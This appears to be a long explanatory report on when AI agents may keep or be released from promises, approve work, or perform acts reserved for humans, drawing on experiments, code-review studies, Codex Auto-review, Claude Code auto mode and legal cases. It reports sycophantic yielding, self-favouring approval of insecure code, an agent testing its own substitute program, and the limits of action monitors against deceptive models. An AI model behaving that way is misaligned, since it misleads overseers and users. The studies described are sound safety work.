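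Rank made more difference when a message was vague. After a hint such as "looks like we won't need a room after all", gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 86% of runs when the hint came from the manager and 22% when it came from a colleague. It usually checked a colleague's hint with the creditor. Wei and colleagues compare the larger models' behaviour to sycophancy, the habit of going along with whoever is talking.

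The models revived a cancelled promise just as easily. When the creditor cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models did the task in 67% to 100% of runs, and only gpt-6.1-sol mostly refused.

Model size does not fully explain the results. Llama-3.1-8B mostly failed to carry out its promises, regardless of who spoke, while gpt-6-luna both carried out promises it had been released from and gave in to people without standing to release it. When allowed to reason before answering, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma carried out far fewer released promises but gave in more often to people without standing. Reasoning seems to have helped them keep track of what people had said, but not judge who could release them from a promise.

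### A written policy and a ledger

The one-paragraph written policy allowed only the requester, or someone the requester had named, to cancel a request. Managers did not have this power automatically, and if anyone else tried to cancel, the assistant was supposed to check with the requester. The policy largely fixed the problem in the larger models, which began to ask the requester before dropping a promise. It helped much less with models that lost track of cancellations, and it made one of them considerably worse.

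| Model | Carried out a released promise: no policy | With policy | With ledger only | Right response: no policy | With policy | With policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 62% | 6% | 32% | 44% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 43% | 4% | 36% | 59% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 25% | 24% | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% | 49% | 0% | 29% | 49% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 8% | 0% | 35% | 63% | 73% |
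| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% | 0% | not tested | 50% | 81% | not tested |

With the policy, gpt-6-luna carried out released promises in 49% of runs, compared with 21% without it. Four repetitions of the experiment, two of them with paraphrased instructions, gave similar results, with rates of 16% to 32% without the policy and 46% to 51% with it.

Wei and colleagues don't explain the increase, but another of their tests suggests a reason. After every message, they showed the models a note listing the open promise and the person the assistant owed it to. The note still listed the promise as open after the creditor cancelled it. With this note, Gemma carried out 74% of released promises, up from 53%, and gpt-6-luna 37%, up from 21%. When they added a line recording the release, the rates fell to 32% and 3%. The policy may have had a similar effect because it stressed that requests belong to people but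 didn't remind the model that this one had been cancelled.

The researchers then had each model keep a commitment ledger that listed each promise, the person to whom the model owed it, its status and who had last changed it. The model updated the ledger and saw it again after every message. With the ledger and no policy, four of the five models tested almost stopped carrying out released promises. Llama, the fifth, also recorded the releases but often didn't follow its own entries.

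But the ledger alone made the other error worse. Without a rule about who could release a promise, the models recorded a release from someone who had no standing to give one in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on it. The policy and the ledger worked best together. All five models got more cells right with both than with the policy alone, but only gpt-6-luna's improvement, from 49% to 83%, was clearly larger than chance could explain.

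Both errors would probably be rarer if the assistant didn't have to judge who may release a promise. A firm's software could keep a list of those people for each promise, and reject a "released" entry in the ledger if the message behind it came from anyone else. The software could handle Bob's "Don't book Maple" without a model's judgement, though hints and second-hand reports would still need it.

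### Can the principal release a promise too?

The idea that a promise belongs to the person who received it comes from the philosophy of promising. The philosopher David Owens thinks promises serve an interest in authority, rather than an interest in reliable information about what others will do. This interest in authority is separate from any interest in the promise being kept, according to the review of his *Shaping the Normative Landscape* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. When Alice receives a promise, she gains a say over whether the promisor has to act, and she can give it up whenever she likes. *Promises, Rights, and Deontic Control* (Molina, 2020) similarly holds that the recipient gains a full range of control over the promisor's obligation. Alice would not have that control if Bob could also release the promise.

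On this account, an AI agent is poorly placed to make promises because it isn't free to give others control over its future actions. The firm that runs it can tell it to stop, reassign it or switch it off. If Alice alone could cancel the booking, the agent's promise to her would limit the firm's control over its own software without the firm's agreement. It would be even worse if an agent cited a promise to an outsider as a reason not to obey an order to stop.

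Owens's *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* distinguishes promises, in which speakers bind themselves, from commands, in which they bind somebody else. If the manager tells the assistant not to book Maple, her command gives it a reason not to act, but it doesn't follow that Alice has lost her claim. The assistant should leave the room unbooked and immediately tell Alice that it will not keep its promise, and why, so that she can take the matter up with the manager or find another room. The experiment had no separate category for this response. When the policy denied managers the power to release the assistant from its promise, only keeping the promise counted as correct, so an assistant that obeyed the manager and explained this to Alice would have been marked wrong.

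The formula for standing is more flexible than that result suggests, because its third part lets the operator's policy add other people. A firm can use that policy to let managers release promises made to their staff. This fits Singh's view that the context group can release a debtor, since Alice and her manager both belong to the firm, and the firm owns the meeting room.

Promises to outsiders are different. When an agent promises something to a supplier on the firm's behalf, the firm is the debtor. It is not the context, because the supplier doesn't belong to the firm and their dealings take place under trade custom and contract law. If a policy let the purchasing manager release the firm from such promises, the firm would be excusing itself. The manager can still order the agent not to perform, and the agent should obey, but the firm has then broken its promise unless the supplier agrees.

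### An answer by Friday

In the message "You will have our answer by Friday", the supplier is the creditor, the action is giving an answer, and the time window ends on Friday. The firm is the debtor if it gave the agent power to name dates. The message includes no condition, although the answer depends on the purchasing manager's decision.

Whether the agent can keep the promise depends on the firm's systems. The agent can send email, but if its task ends on Wednesday and nothing will restart it, the promise is empty because the agent won't be running when it comes due. The promise is also empty if the manager has to decide and the agent has no way to put the decision on her task list.

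If the agent has a scheduler and a task system, it can use them to help keep the promise. Before it writes to the supplier, it should create a task for the manager, due on Thursday, and schedule itself to run on Friday morning. If either call fails, it shouldn't send the message. Even if both succeed, the manager may not decide in time, so a better message would promise only what the agent can do without anyone else's help: "We'll write to you by Friday, with a decision if our purchasing manager has made one."

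Suppose the supplier's sales director writes on Wednesday that the production slot is gone and the firm needn't reply. The sales director speaks for the creditor, so this message ends the promise. The agent should record the release, cancel its Friday task and tell the manager. An agent that made the smaller models' mistake would write on Friday anyway. If its message said "Yes, we'll take it", the supplier could reasonably read it as a new order.

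If a colleague in accounts writes instead, "Don't bother with them, we've found someone cheaper", the promise still stands, and the agent should check with the purchasing manager. She can't release the firm from its promise either, but she can decide how it answers the supplier. The firm promised only to reply, so if she prefers the cheaper offer, the agent can keep the promise by turning the supplier down before the end of Friday.

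## When may an agent approve something?

Unlike a promise, which creates an obligation, an approval removes a barrier. The 40-person firm chooses to hold each invoice until somebody approves it, because it wants a second judgment on whether it owes the money. Building permits work similarly, though decisions by public authorities raise their own problems.

Four conditions follow from that purpose:

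1. The approver isn't the maker. People tend to overlook the same mistake twice, and an employee who is stealing won't report it.
2. The approver has seen the current version of the thing itself. The maker's summary isn't enough, because it may leave out the fault.
3. The approver can refuse. If the only possible answer is yes, there is nothing to judge.
4. The approver answers for the result. Others can ask for reasons, and a careless approver has something to lose.

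An approval that breaks a condition written into the institution's procedure is a misfire. A payment system might ignore an approval from the person who entered the invoice. If the condition isn't written into the procedure, breaking it is closer to an abuse. If the finance manager approves 40 invoices without opening any of them, the firm can pay all 40 and the log looks the same as if she had read every line, but nobody has made the second judgment.

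### Keeping the maker and the approver apart

Accountants call the first condition separation of duties. One employee orders the goods, another confirms that they arrived, and a third approves the invoice. An employee who could do all three could invent a supplier and pay it. With the duties split, a thief needs an accomplice, and more than one person has a chance to catch a mistake.

Programmers have a similar rule for changing shared code. They usually open a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it into the main version. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes this review as the point where a second engineer decides whether to ship the change, edit it lightly or reject it. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, a project can require a set number of approvals before a merge.

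AI agents make it less obvious who the maker is. According to GitHub, if a programmer asks its AI assistant, Copilot, to create a pull request, her approval doesn't count toward the required number, so somebody else has to approve it. The rule treats the person who gave the instruction as a maker too, which seems right. Otherwise she could have Copilot write code and get it into the product without any colleague seeing it.

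Accepting finished work is also a form of approval. A homeowner who accepts a decorator's work gives up a reason to withhold payment, and a team that merges a pull request lets everyone build on it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens when nobody performs this step. They gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. The agents treated a request as done once their own tests passed. On average they completed 51% of the chains, and requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. When the agent received an outside message that a request had failed and had one chance to repair the work, completion rose to 59%, even though the message didn't include what was wrong.

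### An AI approves a person's work

Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let GitHub's Copilot approve pull requests, with its approval counting toward those required just as a teammate's would (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. An approval lapses if anyone adds new code. Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the change looks ready to approve, but this doesn't count toward the requirement.

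The assessment and the approval may rest on the same reading of the code. They differ in the way Austin distinguishes reacting favourably from exercising authority, and the administrator's decision turns the assessment into an approval.

Copilot meets the first three conditions fairly well when a person wrote the change. It isn't the maker, it can read the code, and it can withhold approval. But it takes its review instructions from the version under review, so the author of a change can rewrite those instructions in the same pull request. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions. A firm that counts Copilot's approvals should not let it approve changes to its instruction files, so that a person has to look at them.

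The fourth condition is harder to meet. A programmer who disputes one of Copilot's comments can write a reply, but Copilot doesn't see it. Only the administrator who switched approvals on can answer, and she hasn't seen the particular change, so she can only explain why changes of that kind didn't need a human reviewer. That explanation may be good enough for spelling corrections in a help page, but it is weak if the change broke the login system.

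### How many faults do AI reviewers miss?

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The best reviewer, Opus (the largest model) at high effort, still accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Haiku, the smallest, accepted 78% at low effort.

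These were difficult cases, since the tests had already filtered out the obvious failures. The stricter tests may also have rejected acceptable changes, because for 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product puts every change through AI review, so they had little reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

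A reviewer like this is still useful. The researchers estimate that about one in six Django changes that pass the standard tests is wrong. Of 1,000 such changes, about 167 would be wrong, and a reviewer that accepts 45% of wrong changes would let through about 75 of them. Across all settings, the models rejected about 9% of the correct changes. At that rate, the reviewer would cut the share of wrong changes among those accepted from 17% to about 9%, and programmers would have to deal with about 70 unnecessary rejections.

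Results on other tests were no better. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest review agents detected about a third of known defects, while Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

One coding agent erred in the opposite direction. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), it accepted none of 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. The logs show that it ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, and in 168 of these it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. An approver that works this way hasn't tested the program it is judging, so it fails the second condition even when its verdict is right.

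### An AI approves another AI's work

Anthropic sets a fairly strict default for its coding agent, Claude Code. In its "auto mode", a second model checks actions before they run. By default, this model blocks Claude from merging a pull request that no human has approved and from approving its own pull requests.

An experimental feature for teams of agents is much looser. One Claude session leads the team, and the others may have to submit a plan before they edit files. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the software approves each plan as soon as it arrives, so nobody reviews it or has a chance to refuse it. "Plan approved" in the record therefore doesn't mean that anyone thought the plan was good. The later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks, which limits the damage a bad plan can do.

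When the reviewer does look, it may be too lenient if the work is its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models judged code and other actions. Models often rated the same work as safer or more correct when they appeared to have just produced it in the same conversation than when it was presented in a new conversation as something a user had supplied. For one test, the researchers planted comments encouraging insecure programming in code files, and kept the cases where a model had followed them. In one set-up, the model was five times more likely to approve the resulting code in the conversation where it had written the code than in a new one.

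Letting the models reason more didn't reliably help. Telling a model "you wrote this" also made little difference, as long as it saw the code in a new conversation. So the easiest remedy is to start a new conversation for the review. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less biased, but starting a new conversation takes so little effort that there is hardly a reason not to.

### Are two copies of one model two judgments?

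A new conversation removes the temptation to defend earlier work, but it doesn't remove blind spots. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and a fault gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, they jointly miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they always miss the same faults, they jointly miss 10%, and the second reviewer has added nothing. In between, the joint rate is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

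where *m* is the rate at which each reviewer misses faults and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for models that had to pick the better of two answers. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Two smaller models that differed only in the random seed used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. Judging answers is a different task from finding faults, so the middle rows of this table are only illustrative.

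| Correlation between the reviewers' errors | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.36 (small models with different seeds) | 42 |
| 0.56 (leading models from three companies) | 60 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 100 |

Two exact copies of a model that receive the same input, with all randomness switched off, belong in the last row. But buying the second reviewer from another company may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong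 answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents make human inspection unnecessary. It concedes that a model may silently approve a change where an unsure human would speak up, and that a reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. Its main remedy is to require several different agents to review each change and agree. The table gives this proposal some support, since even at a correlation of 0.56 a second reviewer cuts the missed faults from 100 to 60. But that is far more than the 10 a firm would expect if it assumed the reviewers' errors were independent. Requiring agreement also makes it more likely that correct work is rejected, because either reviewer can reject it.

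Greater variety among the models helps up to a point. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the group's votes carried as much information as those of 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the small models made many more mistakes as well as different ones, and a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a vote of just three leading models (93.3%).

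A firm can make reviewers more independent by giving them different evidence. If one reviewer reads the code and another runs it, they are less likely to miss the same fault than two reviewers who both read it. People bring different evidence too, such as a memory of the customer asking for something else on the phone.

### An AI approves its own next step

Coding agents traditionally ask the user for approval before risky steps, such as deleting files or sending data over the internet. Users get tired of these requests and approve nearly all of them, so the companies that make the agents have begun to let a model decide instead.

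OpenAI introduced such a system, called Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted area where it needs no approval. To act outside the sandbox, it needs approval from a separate agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system's use with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

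So, strictly speaking, Codex doesn't approve its own step. Trębacz and colleagues separate acting from reviewing because an agent trained to complete tasks is pushed to treat an approval as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. OpenAI keeps the sandbox and its limits the same and changes only who answers the request.

Most requests are harmless, so a 99% approval rate doesn't by itself mean the reviewer approves them without checking. A better measure is how often it refuses when it should. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled the reviewer, and that it offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

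Anthropic made its own version, auto mode, which was the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode refused 89% of the same commands. The comparison somewhat overstates auto mode's advantage, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose.

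The same data show that a second judgment may add little. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only 6 of them, so requiring both approvals would still have let 110 through. A careful human reviewer might have caught many more, but a firm can't count on that just because its procedure requires a human reviewer.

Auto mode illustrates two of the four conditions. When Claude Code itself sends an action to the second model for review, it includes the user's messages and the proposed action but leaves out the contents of web pages and files that Claude has read, so hostile text in them can't influence the reviewer directly. The reviewer needs to see the action it is approving, but not everything that led the agent to propose it. If a check produces no verdict, Claude Code doesn't treat that as approval.

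The user or administrator who chose the mode is still accountable for the actions it allows. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its training material for companies describes a process in which an engineer accepts the agent's plan before any coding starts, a log records who accepted it, and riskier changes go to a more senior person.

### "The manager approved it"

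When one agent tells another that "the manager approved it", it is reporting a declaration, and even a true report doesn't approve anything. The report is evidence that an approval exists, and how good that evidence is depends on the agent that sent it.

Reports also change as agents pass them on. Suppose the purchasing manager looks at a quotation and writes "looks fine to me" in a chat. The purchasing agent tells an accounting agent that the manager has approved the supplier. The accounting agent then records the supplier's first invoice as "approved by purchasing manager". Each agent changed the report only slightly, but the firm now has a record of an approval that nobody gave.

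Under Anthropic's rules for teams of agents, one agent can't consent on the user's behalf. The software notifies an agent when a message comes from another agent rather than the user, and in auto mode the reviewing model treats a relayed claim of approval as untrusted input. Claude can't infer the user's approval either. If the user has said "wait until I review before deploying", the restriction still applies even if Claude concludes that the review has happened.

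A manager can approve something through somebody else, for example by telling her assistant, "Let accounts know I approve this one." The assistant's message then conveys her approval. The accounts department can't tell from the message alone whether the assistant is mistaken, so it has to check with her or look for an entry she made herself.

### Approving the invoice

In January, the supplier of the delivery-tracking service sends an invoice for €200. The purchasing agent shouldn't approve it, because it chose the service and accepted the terms, which makes it the maker. If it judges the invoice in the conversation where it placed the order, it also does so under the conditions in which Khullar and colleagues found models most lenient.

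Suppose the firm gives the job to a second AI agent, supplied by another company, and the agent compares the invoice with the order. They match, because the first agent mistakenly ordered two years of service at €200 a month. The second agent approves the invoice, and the firm pays for a service its manager wanted only for December. A better model wouldn't have helped, since both documents contain that mistake. The reviewer needs the manager's original request, which said one month.

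The firm should therefore give the reviewing agent three documents that the purchasing agent didn't write: the invoice, the manager's request, and a note from whoever received the goods or used the service. The reviewing agent can approve the invoice or send it to the finance manager with a reason. If it doesn't answer, the invoice stays unpaid. For small invoices, an ordinary script could compare the amounts and dates more reliably than a model, leaving the model to read requests that people wrote in their own words.

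The finance manager is responsible for this arrangement. She decides which invoices the agent may approve, reads a sample of them, and approves the large ones herself. In this case the reviewing agent would find that the request was for one month and send her the January invoice. The firm may still owe the money, because refusing to approve an invoice doesn't cancel a contract, but she would learn about the two-year term after one unexpected invoice instead of 23.

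If the purchasing agent replies that "the purchasing manager has approved the longer contract", the reviewing agent should look for an entry made under the manager's own login. If there isn't one, it should ask her, and include the length of the contract and the full €4,800 in the question.

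## Which acts should only a human perform?

The 40-person firm can let an AI agent approve invoices because its directors decide who approves them. Nobody has the same freedom over a wedding, a prescription or a tax ruling, because laws and customs reserve such acts for humans. They do so for four main reasons: the law may require that somebody has thought about the matter, the act may call for discretion, it may express a person's own stance, or the people it affects may be owed a human who can answer for it. Some of these reasons would apply even to an AI system that never made a mistake, while others rest on the judgment that today's systems make too many.

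### A decision that nobody had made

In December 2014, the Australian Taxation Office sent a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich, who owed about A$822,000 in tax and A$344,000 in interest. On a natural reading of the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January as full settlement of the debt. Pintarich paid, but the office then denied that it had agreed to forgive the interest.

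An officer had produced the letter from a template for bulk mailings. According to Accountants Daily, the template didn't let the officer change the wording or the interest calculation. The Deputy Commissioner's name appeared at the bottom, but nobody signed the letter.

Pintarich lost *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) in the Federal Court of Australia by two judges to one. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that no official had reached, so in Austin's terms it was a misfire.

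The rule is sensible because Parliament gave officials the power to forgive interest so that they would consider whether a taxpayer deserved it. Public money shouldn't be lost because a template was badly worded. But the rule also makes taxpayers pay for mistakes in letters produced by the office's own software. If a private creditor had sent the same letter, a court would have asked how a reasonable reader would understand it. The tax office could instead rely on what had happened inside the office, which Pintarich couldn't see.

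Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought it unfair for an official to disown something sent out in the form of a decision. He also argued that the legal idea of a decision has to change as machines take over more of the process. The majority's rule could also hurt people who want to challenge an automated refusal, because one of the main routes to judicial review in Australia covers only "decisions".

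Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. The tax office maintained that the ruling simply followed earlier cases, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*. But one of its own senior officers called the refusal to forgive the interest "a bad look", a phrase used as the title of a journal article on the case, *‘It is a bad look’*.

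Parliament can remove the requirement at any time. Australia's Migration Act already lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats those decisions as the minister's own. In November 2024, the government began consulting on general rules for automated decisions. The consultation followed a royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that used crude income averaging to demand money from welfare recipients who often owed nothing.

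So the mental-process rule depends little on how reliable the machine is. Even a letter with perfect arithmetic and careful wording would have failed to bind the office, though a careless one could bind it if a statute provided for that.

### When the official has a choice

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated administrative act only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An authority has discretion when the law permits an action but doesn't require it, such as ordering the owner of an illegal extension to pull it down. A margin of assessment is room for judgment in applying a vague standard, such as whether an exam answer is good enough to pass. Income tax assessments normally involve neither, and German tax offices issue many without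 an official looking at the file.

Officials use their discretion less freely than this suggests, because authorities write guidelines so that similar cases get similar results. Software can follow a guideline at least as consistently as a tired official, but under German law following it isn't enough. A court can overturn a decision if the official didn't consider whether the case was unusual, because that official failed to exercise discretion.

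That answer worked well against the software of 2017, which could apply a rule but couldn't understand a letter explaining why the rule would be cruel in a particular case. A language model can read such a letter, compare it with earlier cases and suggest an exception. The question is whether it does this reliably enough. A model's mistakes could also do more damage than an official's, because the same model might decide every case in the country and misjudge the same kind of hardship each time.

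Better models don't settle who should choose, however. When a city has money to inspect only some of its restaurants, officials have to decide whether to start with the dirtiest kitchens or the ones that serve the most children. Greater accuracy can't determine the right answer, which depends on what the city cares about. Voters can remove the council that sets those priorities. If the council sets them and an AI system applies them, the council has still made the important choice. The case for requiring a human is much stronger when the system would set the priorities itself.

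Section 35a covers only *full* automation, so an authority can comply by having an official sign whatever the software proposes. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which suggests that such a signature may add little.

### A hollow apology

Suppose the purchasing agent never sends the answer it promised by Friday, and the supplier has turned away another customer to keep a production slot free. The agent can immediately write "We sincerely apologise", but if nobody at the firm knows about the message, the supplier has received little more than a polite sentence.

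A delegated purchase doesn't have this problem because the supplier wants a customer who is bound to pay, and it gets one whatever the buyer thought or felt. Austin's fifth condition, that the speaker has the required thoughts and feelings, is therefore almost irrelevant to a purchase. It is central to an apology because someone who is owed one wants the people responsible to recognise what they did and regret it, and the words matter mainly as a sign that they do.

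A simple way to tell the two apart is to ask how the other party would react if it learned the principal knew nothing about the act. The supplier would care a good deal if no human knew about the apology, but not if no human had noticed the packaging order.

An agent may still help with the wording. If the purchasing manager reads the draft, means it and sends it, the apology is hers, just as a birthday card with a printed verse still comes from the person who signed it. Organisations can also apologise through a spokesperson. When Kevin Rudd, then Australia's prime minister, apologised in 2008 to Indigenous people whom the authorities had taken from their families as children, he spoke for a parliament that adopted the apology as a motion. Someone with authority at the firm likewise has to decide that the firm is sorry and, preferably, what it will do differently.

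Several other acts depend on the person's own commitment, wishes or permission. A witness who takes an oath accepts a moral duty to tell the truth and liability for perjury if she lies. Marriage vows commit each speaker to a shared life. A will records what its maker wants to happen to her property, and English law lets somebody else sign it only in her presence and at her direction. A patient who consents to an operation allows it to be done to her own body after hearing the risks. If her AI agent ticked the consent box while she was awake and able to answer, the surgeon wouldn't have her consent.

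Yet the law allows stand-ins for some of these acts. Montana permits weddings at which neither spouse is present, and soldiers posted abroad have married this way. A medical power of attorney lets a relative agree to an operation, and an English court can make a will for someone who has lost the mental capacity to do so.

In a proxy wedding, the absent couple have already chosen each other, and the stand-ins only say the words. An AI system could do that if the legislature allowed it. A relative who holds a patient's power of attorney does more, because she makes a decision. But the patient chose her, she decides only once the patient can't, and she is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

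This last case is the hardest for anyone who wants to exclude AI. Relatives often guess wrongly, and a system that had read twenty years of the patient's letters might be more accurate, which would be a reason to use it. A patient might still prefer her daughter, because she trusts her and because the daughter will have to live with the result, but another patient might reasonably choose the system. While the patient can speak for herself, though, even a perfect prediction that she would say yes doesn't count as her saying yes.

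### Someone who has to answer

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement.

Three broad exceptions allow a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the organization must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

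Organisations might try to avoid the EU's rule on automated decisions by adding a human at the last step. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. The court held that producing a credit score already counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

For simple errors, such as a mixed-up address, a bank could fairly object that applicants would be better served by good software, since a second system might correct the mistake within minutes and a hurried clerk who agrees with the computer is no help. But suppose the bank's policy counts a two-year career break against applicants, and a woman who spent those years caring for her father says that this is unfair. The software may have applied the policy flawlessly. She needs somebody who can defend the policy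 or change it, and who has something to lose if the answer is bad. An AI system could explain the policy clearly, but as Butlin and Viebahn's discussion of sanctions suggests, there is little reason to think it has anything to lose.

The need for such a person doesn't disappear as systems improve. If a system is wrong once in 10,000 cases, the person affected by that error needs a hearing just as much, and may find it harder to convince anyone. But this reason doesn't rule out letting an AI system make the original decision, as long as a human with enough time, information and authority hears the objection. The same firm could let an agent sort job applications if it also gave rejected candidates a named person to write to, who could put them back on the list.

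### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Prescribing normally requires a licence, which software can't hold. In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive particular state rules for one company. For Doctronic, it made exceptions to several laws, including those on professional licensing, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

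The system checks for side effects, allergies and drug interactions, and then renews a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out what it may not do. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and patients and pharmacists can always ask for a human. The response also describes three phases:

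1. A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The system sends renewals directly, and physicians review them soon afterwards.
3. Physicians check a random sample.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day, saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The American College of Physicians objected to the later phases in particular. It argued that a request for more tablets may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that a physician should review each decision as it is made.

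Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the system declined to renew, physicians agreed 69% of the time and otherwise thought it was too cautious.

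These figures are encouraging but limited. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent evaluation. Agreement between the system and a physician also doesn't show that patients did well. About three months in, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found potential weaknesses, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

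The state has since tightened the rule for leaving the first phase. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions. With 191 drugs on the list, that would have been little more than one prescription per drug. Now each group of drugs has to reach 250 separately, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, and the office must still approve the move. Even 250 is not many. If none of them went seriously wrong, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none:

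(1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

That may be acceptable for a drug where a serious error means a rash, but it isn't for a heart drug. The state has removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list.

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Its initial term ran until October 2026, and it would end then unless the office extended it. Utah had gone further with another company, Nolla Health, which since September 2026 has been allowed to issue *first* prescriptions, though only to adults with mild or moderate acne and only for treatments applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its work daily.

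To leave the first stage, Nolla's system has to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a rule that blocks a prescription in cases such as pregnancy. Doctronic's system would fail a 95% test if only agreement with the first physician counted (91%), but would pass if the second physician was included (97%). An institution that sets such a threshold should therefore say in advance how it will count disagreements.

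Whether Utah has moved the act of prescribing to AI is debatable. Every prescription is still issued under the name and licence of a physician, who approves it directly or through a protocol set for the system. In the later phases, this makes each renewal a conditional act in Green and Michel's sense. The physician has approved in advance all renewals that meet the protocol, and the system determines which ones do. The patient keeps the right to sue, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or set aside money to cover claims. Someone is therefore accountable for a mistake, although the physician may not have known about the patient before the complaint.

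But Utah can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval, and that federal law may limit prescribing to licensed humans. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in renewals. The pilots therefore depend partly on the FDA not intervening, and a later administration could change that.

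### What better systems would change

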